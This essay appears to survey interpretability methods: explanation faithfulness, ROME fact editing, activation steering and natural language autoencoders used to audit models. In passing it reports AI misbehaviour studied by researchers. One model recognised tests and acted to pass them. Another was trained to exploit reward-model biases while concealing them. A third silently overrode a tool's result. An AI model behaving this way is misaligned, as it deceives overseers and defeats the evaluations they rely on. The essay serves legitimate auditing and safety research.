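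Part of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that the answer would change between the two cases. When the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 18.2 per cent of the time with them. Predictors that started out more accurate gained less. Explanations added 11.9 percentage points to the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B but only 4.8 to that of Gemini 3 Flash.

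*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. They also helped human participants. The gain depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, and the alterations that produced the largest gains for the weaker judge did not always do the same for the stronger one. Hong and Roth measure almost the same thing as Mayne's team, but they call it usefulness.

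### Is better prediction the same as faithfulness?

The difference in names matters. Mayne's team starts from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make people better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. Few people would object to that requirement, but the team also uses the gain as its measure of faithfulness, and calls explanations that score 1 perfectly faithful.

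There is a good case for judging explanations by predictive gain, which is how much they improve predictions of the model's behavior. Nobody can directly compare a language model's reasoning with its explanation. Older tests check whether the model admits to using a misleading hint planted in the question, or look for mistakes in its written reasoning. More capable models fall for fewer hints and make fewer mistakes, so these tests have less to measure. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. Predictive gain can be measured for any model, including those whose internals are secret. It is also a harder test than matching past decisions, because the predictor has to work out what the model will do when some of the facts change.

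The objection is that defining faithfulness as predictive gain assumes an answer to what the two sides disagree about, which is whether an unfaithful explanation can improve prediction. The clock-face account of modular addition would score 1, although the network doesn't add that way. People who insist on faithfulness want to know whether the explanation matches the process behind the answers, partly because a match would be a reason to expect good predictions in the future.

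The definition also has odd consequences. An explanation would become less faithful when a better predictor read it, even though neither the explanation nor the model had changed. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users scored higher than the chains of thought, which were over five times as long. The definition therefore counts the explanations as more faithful, even if the model relied on its chain of thought to reach its answer. The team suggests that the length of the chains of thought may have made it harder for predictors to find the relevant parts. If so, the score partly measures how easy a text is to use.

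Mayne's team remarks that better prediction does not by itself confirm that an explanation contains the true criteria, and then swaps in other models' explanations. The score is easier to defend as a measure of how faithful an explanation is, for a particular reader, to the model's behaviour on inputs close to a given one. Other tests stay closer to the older meaning of faithfulness. For example, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted errors into a model's written reasoning and checked whether this caused lasting changes in its activations.

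Even as a measure of behaviour, the score depends on which related inputs the researchers choose. Suppose an observer predicts 80 per cent of the lending model's decisions unaided, and 95 per cent after being told that it decides by income. The explanation scores 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, twice the score of the best model in the study, although it leaves out the only thing the lending model uses. If the applicants in each pair differed only in income band, the explanation would lead to the wrong prediction every time and the score would fall below zero.

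Mayne and colleagues avoid pairs that differ in only one feature because changing one feature alone can produce people who do not exist, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. They draw both cases from real records instead, which is sensible for predicting decisions about real people. But few high earners live in the rejected postcodes, so real records also preserve the correlation between income and postcode that makes the income explanation look good. The records therefore contain few people like the one the rejected applicant is asking about, someone with the same address and a better salary.

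### When a good forecast is enough

If the lender's finance department only wants to know how many loans the model will approve next month, the income explanation is good enough. It correctly predicts 500 approvals out of 1,000, because the 25 people it wrongly expects the model to approve cancel out the 25 it wrongly expects the model to reject. More generally, an explanation that only predicts well is enough when the new cases resemble the tested ones, the errors do little harm or average out, and nobody uses the explanation to decide what to change. The department should still check its forecasts regularly, because they could become less accurate as people move house.

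The same explanation is not good enough for advising applicants, because the advice is a claim about what would happen if one thing changed. It is also not good enough for anyone concerned with particular people, because the 5 per cent of errors are not random. They include every high earner in a rejected postcode, and those people will get the same unexplained refusal each time they apply. Mayne's team similarly warns that its own score is an average and may not offer enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

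Testing the explanation on more applicants of the usual kind would not expose the problem. The income and postcode accounts predict the same decision for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so those cases cannot show which is right. The other 50 can, because the postcode account predicts all of them correctly and the income account predicts none. An analyst who already suspected that postcode mattered could pick out those 50 in advance. One who did not could look at the 25 refusals that the income account failed to predict and ask what those applicants had in common.

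## Does successful editing or steering require a true account of the model?

The lender's analyst gave bad advice because nobody had changed an applicant's income and watched what the model did. People who edit or steer a network make such changes all the time and see the result at once, but several experiments have found that a successful change usually doesn't show that the explanation behind it was right. A researcher who claims that a model stores a fact in a certain layer may change that layer and get a different answer from the model even if the claim is wrong.

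### How to rewrite a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. On the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. On the third, they keep the noise but restore the saved activation at one layer and token. The activation's tracing effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle" compared with the second run.

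Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the MLP layers, which sit between the attention steps. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

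They tested this by rewriting facts. Each MLP layer ends by multiplying a vector k by a matrix of weights W. They treated W as a memory, in which k is a key that stands for the subject and Wk is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changed the weights to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

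Here C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The choice of u keeps the change small for the keys that ordinary text produces. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

They tested the editing method on 7,500 false facts. After each edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and it did so on 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it still preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote about his work with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

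Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the average tracing effects were largest. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Where the fact is and where the edit works

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default because of the average tracing results. But tracing places many individual facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the location matters, editing layer 6 should work better for the facts that tracing places there.

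Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each of them at nine different layers. They scored an edit by the share of the possible gain it achieved:

(probability of the false answer after − before) / (1 − before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

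These figures need some care because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for the location to explain. But the team found the same pattern with paraphrases, with neighbouring subjects, and with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. Across those, the choice of layer left plenty unexplained, accounting for 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, yet the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 points. Tracing helped most on a task the team built to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Even there, editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result.

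Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Meng's team had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. If this is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer can store the fact, not that it did so before the edit. Hase's team still thinks tracing shows where the model carries information, but not where a change would have the most effect.

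### Random locations that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem when the edit targets a behaviour instead of a fact. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each attention head of a language model to tell true answers from false ones. They picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added to each a direction that separated the two kinds of answer. The model became more truthful, which suggested that those heads encode truthfulness.

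Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. As a control, they applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads and often saw no noticeable effect. The control was flawed because the method estimates the direction from the same activations the probes read. If a head's activations barely distinguish true from false, the estimate is mostly noise, so the intervention fails whether or not the head could control the behaviour.

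To compare the heads fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small change on pairs of true and false answers, letting it act only through the chosen heads. Editing the 16 probe-selected heads this way worked about as well as editing every head in the model. Editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched the edit to all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

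A successful edit is poor evidence of what a head was doing beforehand, because a trained edit is probably powerful enough to install truthfulness in a head that had nothing to do with it. The probe-selected heads still did slightly better when the model had to choose between fixed answers, so they might affect which answer the model rates as true without controlling what it writes. Wang and Veitch allow for this but say their results don't establish it. They studied one model and one behaviour, which is enough for a counterexample but doesn't show how often inferring a head's role from a successful edit fails.

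### A change that opens a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which a change in the wrong place can produce the right effect. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal units with the values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds x, but its weight is zero, so it has no effect. The second would have an effect if it ever changed, but it is always 0.

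Suppose the input is 1, and we overwrite part of the network with the values it has when the input is 5. If that part carries x, the output should become 5.

| What we overwrite | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal direction, h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row we overwrite a direction instead of a unit. The network's position along the diagonal depends on the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1 for our input and 5 for the other. We set the sum to 5 and leave the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, which gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The second unit, which never changes when the network runs normally, now adds 4 to the output.

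The output is exactly what we would get by overwriting h₃. The first half of the diagonal varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The intervention used that variation to change the second half, which does affect the output but stays constant without the intervention. Someone who saw only the output would therefore wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries x.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small on the "Mary and John" sentences. To avoid the repeated name, the model keeps track of whether it came first or second in the opening clause. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to heads in later layers, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. The team searched automatically for a direction in that MLP that would make the model behave as if the two names were swapped. Overwriting the direction they found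 cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent on average.

Overwriting the layer's entire activation raised the preference by 8 per cent, which casts doubt on that apparent discovery. When they removed the part of the direction that later steps ignore, overwriting the remaining part cut the preference by only 13.5 per cent. Overwriting the ignored part alone had no effect. The layer computes 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768 combinations of them, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions can vary without affecting the output.

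The method doesn't always mislead. The team also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. The direction they found there cut the preference by 140.7 per cent, so the model now favoured the wrong name. With the ignored part removed, the direction still cut the preference by 127.5 per cent.

Makelov and colleagues also show that overwriting one direction is roughly equivalent to a weight edit of the kind ROME makes. An edit could therefore change a fact at a layer that never stored it, by opening a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This may explain why Hase's team could edit facts successfully almost anywhere.

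### The reply, and what remains of the dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) was written by a group that includes the inventors of the search method Makelov's team used. Its lead author is not the Wu who studied reorderings of five items. The paper's first objection is that the test for an illusion fails on the toy network, because it also classifies h₃, the unit that genuinely carries x, as an illusion. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so most of the h₃ direction counts as ignored, and the part that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Overwriting along that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

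The figure of 1.8 comes from using the remaining part at its shortened length. If we first rescale it to length 1, as Makelov's definition of overwriting a direction requires, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to help their case. But the diagonal then passes too, because the remaining part of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network. Makelov's team had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there, since one can redescribe the three units so that the two directions swap roles. They argue that redescribing a real model in a similar way would require mixing the activations of separate components.

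The second objection is that overwriting the MLP direction in GPT-2 made the model give the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu's team takes this to mean that the search for a direction failed, and reports figures of around 85 per cent from its own work on another model. Makelov's team prefers to measure how far the model's preference shifts, because several components share the job and the answer would change if three of them each moved the preference by half. I think Wu's team is right that 4.2 per cent is too low to support a claim that the direction encodes the order of the names. But it is still odd that one direction has such a large effect when the layer as a whole has almost none.

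Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They agree that the effect will be common, but they attribute it to how networks represent things. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and a good direction will often include some of that variation.

Much of this is a disagreement about words, since both teams accept the arithmetic. The factual part is whether the MLP layer normally passes on information about which name came first to later layers. If it did, replacing its whole activation should have pushed the model towards the wrong name. It didn't, so that claim is false, whatever we call the direction. A person who only wants to push the model towards the wrong name can still use the direction. It is still unclear whether directions that flip most answers also rely on unused routes. The residual-stream direction flipped 74.8 per cent of answers and passed the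 test, but that is a single case in a different part of the network.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known practical use of steering raises the same question about what a direction means. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The DeepMind team uses this as its leading example of pragmatic interpretability, and describes the subtraction as a partial remedy.

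The direction was clearly useful, but how useful depends on what it represents. Subtracting any large enough vector can disturb a model, so the rise has to be compared with the effect of subtracting random vectors of the same length. Even if those have no effect, two explanations remain. The direction may represent only the model's recognition that it is being tested, in which case the steered model behaves more as it would in real use. Or it may also represent something like general caution, in which case subtracting it makes the model behave worse than it ever would in real use, and some of the 8 per cent comes from the steering itself.

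Steering the model on tasks it already treats as real could distinguish these two explanations. If the direction carries only the recognition of tests, subtracting it on those tasks should change very little. If it carries caution, the model should behave worse there too.

Anthropic already had reason to distrust the 0 per cent, because the model could recognise the tests. Steering gave some indication of how the model might behave when it didn't recognise them, but only if the direction's label is at least roughly true. The 8 per cent is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. It could be too low, because steering only partly suppressed the recognition, or too high, if steering also removed some restraint. Anthropic used the direction to investigate something else, as Hacking's physicists used electrons, but Hacking also expected investigators to understand their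 instrument's effects.

### Steering where nothing needs fixing

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, ran a similar check on a different problem, asking small language models whether one statement follows from another. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct always answered yes. This is right for "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice" and wrong for "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice". It missed all 4,957 contradictions in a set of 16,384 questions.

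Yuan and Vlachos averaged the model's late-layer activations on questions it got right, subtracted the average on questions it got wrong, and steered with the difference. The model then got every question right on the types it had been failing. But when they steered on 500 questions of the types it already handled well, its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and 298 answers became false claims of a contradiction. Steering therefore does not seem to have repaired the model's reasoning.

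The direction seems mainly to have made the model say "contradiction". Raising that word's score directly had the same effect, including on three other reasoning benchmarks. Steering only at the answer token produced the full improvement, while steering only during the written reasoning produced none. The way the direction was built made this likely, because the model gave the same answer to every question. Its successes were therefore nearly all questions of one type and its failures nearly all of the other, so the difference between them had no particular connection with good reasoning.

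In Yuan and Vlachos's table of results by steering strength, accuracy is perfect at strengths from 0.25 to 1 but falls to 68.3 per cent at 1.5, the strength they used. This seems to conflict with their claim that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the other answers. If the table is right, the damage may come from steering too strongly. The comparison between tokens is better evidence that the steering bypassed the reasoning, because it shows which part of the output the steering acted on.

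Their study also tested whether accurately detecting an error helps to correct it. A probe on the early layers predicted which questions the model would get wrong, with an error rate below 1 per cent. But steering at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63.4 to 78.9 per cent, and caused 3,465 side effects. The model failed on one type of question and almost never on the other, so the probe only had to recognise the type of question to predict the errors. Its low error rate therefore doesn't show that it detected why the model fails.

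### From control to understanding, and from understanding to control

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what each kind of evidence supports, using refusal as one example. Even if activity along the direction r correlates with refusal, and changing r changes how often the model refuses, that does not show that r is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. It also does not show which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered, which requires evidence about that case.

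Controlling a model is evidence of understanding it only when the account behind the edit predicts more than the effect the edit was designed to produce. If a layer stores the Space Needle's location, an equally well-chosen edit should fail at other layers, but ROME's edits mostly worked there too. If the edit changed the model's representation of the location, the model should also give new answers to questions that depend on it, such as which country the Space Needle is in. Makelov's team cites work showing that editing one fact often fails to change related facts. A steering direction called "better reasoning" should not change correct answers. Any one of these predictions could come true by luck, but a badly wrong account seems unlikely to get them all right.

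Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it, for a different reason. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can be very accurate while steering along the same direction has no reliable effect. In the toy network, x can be read perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ has no effect. The second unit contains no information about x, but changing it is an excellent way to change the output. A completely true account of where information is located can therefore be the wrong guide to where to intervene.

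Understanding a model can still help with controlling it. Tracing correctly suggested that the last token of the subject's name was the place to edit, at least on average, and Meng's team got its formula from the idea of a layer as a memory. Hase and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that interpretability will never improve editing. A person who wants to change a network needs to know how a change spreads through the rest of it. In the toy network, knowing that the output is 2h₂ + h₃ is enough to predict the result of any change to any unit, including changes that no ordinary input would cause. Someone who knows only that h₁ and h₃ both contain x can't tell which of the two to change.

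## Can an unfaithful explanation help an audit or a search for faults?

Someone who edits a network already knows which behaviour they want to change, but an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is, and needs ideas about where to look. An unfaithful explanation can still suggest a correct idea, which is useful if the auditor can confirm it some other way. If the idea is wrong, the auditor loses the time it takes to rule it out.

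In 2025 Samuel Marks and others devised a game to test this kind of search. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors tried to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows about these supposed flaws in reward models and exploits them; noticing only that it puts chocolate in everything is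 not enough.

Auditors who won earlier versions of the game needed the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that interpretability tools helped them by tracing the odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it. In a follow-up by Bricken and others, automated auditors won with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training text lacked the Oxford documents. The successful SAE may have done little more than help the auditors find incriminating text. Real developers might have no such text to find, because the harmful data is very rare or because no particular data caused the problem.

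### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente's team wanted to find the motive in the model's activations instead. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), has one language model describe another's activations. It uses three copies of the same model. The target processes a text as usual, and researchers save its activation h at one token and one layer. The verbaliser receives h in its prompt, where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer h came from, reads those passages without access to h and outputs a vector ĥ.

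Training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by trial and reward, and becomes more likely to write the kind of text that lets the reconstructor get close to h. Neither model is told what h means.

This objective does not require English. In early runs that started from plain copies of the target, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they instructed to describe what a model reading the text must be "thinking about". A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style.

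The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (the NLA's error) / (the error from always guessing the average activation)

For example, if the error were 0.15 for the NLA and 0.5 for the average, the score would be 0.7. The summaries alone typically give 0.3 to 0.4, and further training brought the Claude NLAs to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

A score of 0.7 shows that the text carries a good deal of information about the activation in a form this reconstructor can use, but not that the sentences are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The remark about "sorry" may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. The remark about bad news, which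 is the part an auditor cares about, raises the score only to the extent that it moves the vector towards h, and a false remark that moved the vector equally far would raise the score by the same amount.

There is some pressure for explanations to be true. When Fraser-Taliente's team deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the trend was noisy. All those claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment does not show whether the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

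In a draft paper, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how much of this pressure remains when two explanations are nearly the same. He used the reconstructor to judge pairs of texts by which one it turned into a vector closer to the real activation. The verbaliser's own text beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with one claim falsified, it won 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With only 35 conversations and one small NLA, that result is compatible with chance. He also had to treat the verbaliser's text as true, but it may already have contained many false claims, which would make one more hard to notice.

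In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models against the passages the models had been reading. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the passage or contradicted it. Not all of these claims were false, because an accurate remark about what the model was going to write next could also count as unsupported, but some were clearly false. An explanation from one of the team's own NLAs also called a man by three other names, even though his real name appeared in the passage.

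The same explanations were informative. A judge that saw nothing else answered questions about the passages, such as their topic or tense, with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy, and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek's team trained its own NLAs on three open models, both useful information and unsupported claims increased during training. Fraser-Taliente's team had earlier found that the rate of false claims in its work with Claude models was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training.

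Fraser-Taliente's own tests of informativeness used five settings in which the researchers knew what an activation should contain. In one, a series of multiple-choice questions had a mark that was always beside the right option or always beside a wrong one, and a grader had to use the explanation to tell which. Scores rose with training, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent on the classification test. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can be used to compare stages of training but do not show that an auditor needs an NLA.

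Better reconstruction does not always make the text more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked NLAs for Qwen3-8B through training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the mathematical method behind an answer and when a book was written. Information that helps an auditor may contribute little to rebuilding one layer's activation, and longer training can remove it from the explanation.

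### What the explanations found in Claude Opus 4.6

Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was auditing before release, occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian. Its NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Four other transcripts, each involving a different language, showed a similar pattern, with mentions of other foreign languages staying near zero.

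The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers began to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They looked and found it. Developers could fix this data without settling whether the explanations described the model's computation well.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct sum, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, outweighed one for the tool's 92.

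The hardest finding to check was that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The team took 50 random tokens from each transcript and marked it as test-aware if the explanation of any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding. It happened in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with users.

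Flagging a transcript when any one of its explanations mentions a test makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If one explanation in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag about 22 per cent of transcripts with 50 explanations each (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The low figure for ordinary conversations rules out errors that common in all kinds of text, but not errors that occur mainly on text that looks like a benchmark.

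As further evidence, the team showed that the measure fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they object that a state that registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. The checks therefore don't show that the state is a belief about being tested. A similar doubt applies to the direction that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fraser-Taliente's team itself considers the figures suitable only for comparing one test or condition with another.

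### Did the explanations win the game?

The team then had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model with the hidden objective. The agent could converse with the model and, in some conditions, use an NLA or an SAE or search the training data. The team trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while agents without one found it in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

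A typical winning agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations, and found a phrase connecting the behaviour to known biases in reward models. NLAs helped agents connect the quirks they had found to a common cause, but did not help them find many more quirks.

The source of the lead is less clear. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned from the Oxford documents. It may have named the Oxford study based on the activation or on its own memory. The activation must make some difference, because an NLA for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model. An explanation that drew partly on the verbaliser's memory would be unfaithful to the activation, but it would still have won the game.

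The advantage of NLAs also depended on which training data the agents could search. When agents could search all of it, NLAs still raised their success rate. When they could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, they often found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model", and NLAs gave no benefit.

### Asking the activation a question

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers a researcher's question about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came next. They then tried it on 20 models, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent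 for the best earlier interpretability method. It also guessed wrong frequently and gave no sign of when it was unsure. (Predictive concept decoders, a variant, make the answer pass through a short list of concepts.)

Asking a specific question can be more efficient than reading an open description, but only for someone who already has a suspicion. Nobody would have thought to ask whether the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian. A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente's team points out that an oracle asked about Russian could guess something plausible, so an unprompted mention of Russian from an NLA is better evidence. Rewording a question changed the scores of the team's own oracles by up to 10 points.

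Both tools have done well at finding secrets that researchers planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested them on behaviour that nobody had planted. For instance, Gemma-3-27B gave 2 to 9 as the range of values returned by a function called with 10 and 2, when the true range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

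An agent read each transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But the NLA text stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

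That is a serious result for anyone who wants an explanation to establish what caused a behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how to come up with hypotheses, because the agent was given each hypothesis and only had to judge it, whereas the hard part in the language case was thinking of the hypothesis.

### What a suggestion costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor reads a batch of explanations and draws 20 suggestions from them. Four are right, all about different problems, and each takes an hour to check. The auditor spends 20 hours and confirms four problems:

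(20 × 1 hour) / 4 = 5 hours per confirmed problem

If an unaided auditor needs eight hours to find a problem, the suggestions save three hours per problem found, even though 80 per cent of them are wrong. With these times, the tool is worth using as long as more than one suggestion in eight is right. If the suggestions came in random order, an auditor who needed only one problem would find it after an average of 4.2 checks.

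The calculation leaves out the computation needed to produce the suggestions. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor has to choose which parts to examine, and that choice already requires some idea of where the problem is.

Reducing false claims can help, but it can also make the suggestions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded their NLAs for claims that another model could verify. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. Vague text contains fewer errors but gives an auditor less to follow up.

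### Where the calculation breaks down

| Invented case, with 20 suggestions of which 4 are right | Hours of checking | False suggestions accepted | Hours per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check takes 1 hour and is reliable | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Each check takes 10 hours and is reliable | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| Each check takes 1 hour but passes half the false suggestions | 20 | 8 | 5 |

At ten hours a check, the tool would be slower than an unaided auditor even if every suggestion were right. Checks are inexpensive when the auditor can edit a prompt and run the model again. The investigations behind the 2026 experiments by Karvonen and colleagues each involved 5 to 15 such edits and cost a dollar or two. But the investigating agent also came up with its own hypotheses, without looking at any activations. When checks are that inexpensive, so is finding problems without an NLA, and the NLA is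 worth its cost only for ideas that such an agent would miss.

Explanations are hardest to check for the problems that worry auditors most. In the game, the researchers knew the answer because they had planted it. Nobody has a known answer for a released model that may be deceiving its developers. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and verify them elsewhere works best where people need it least. They are right that nobody can check a deceptive motive directly, but some motives have consequences that people can test. An auditor who suspected the Haiku model of exploiting reward models could test whether it also followed the five preferences that its training had not taught it to act on. If it did, the suspicion would be much stronger, regardless of the NLA's explanation.

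The cost per real problem looks as good in the table's last row as in the first, but eight of the twelve suggestions that passed the check are false. This can happen when the check shares the tool's errors. The reconstructor is an obvious example of such a check, because it was trained alongside the verbaliser and a single false claim barely changes its output. Looking for repeated claims is a better check but has a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente's team found that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, but a bias that the verbaliser picked up from Claude's summaries would also recur at every token.

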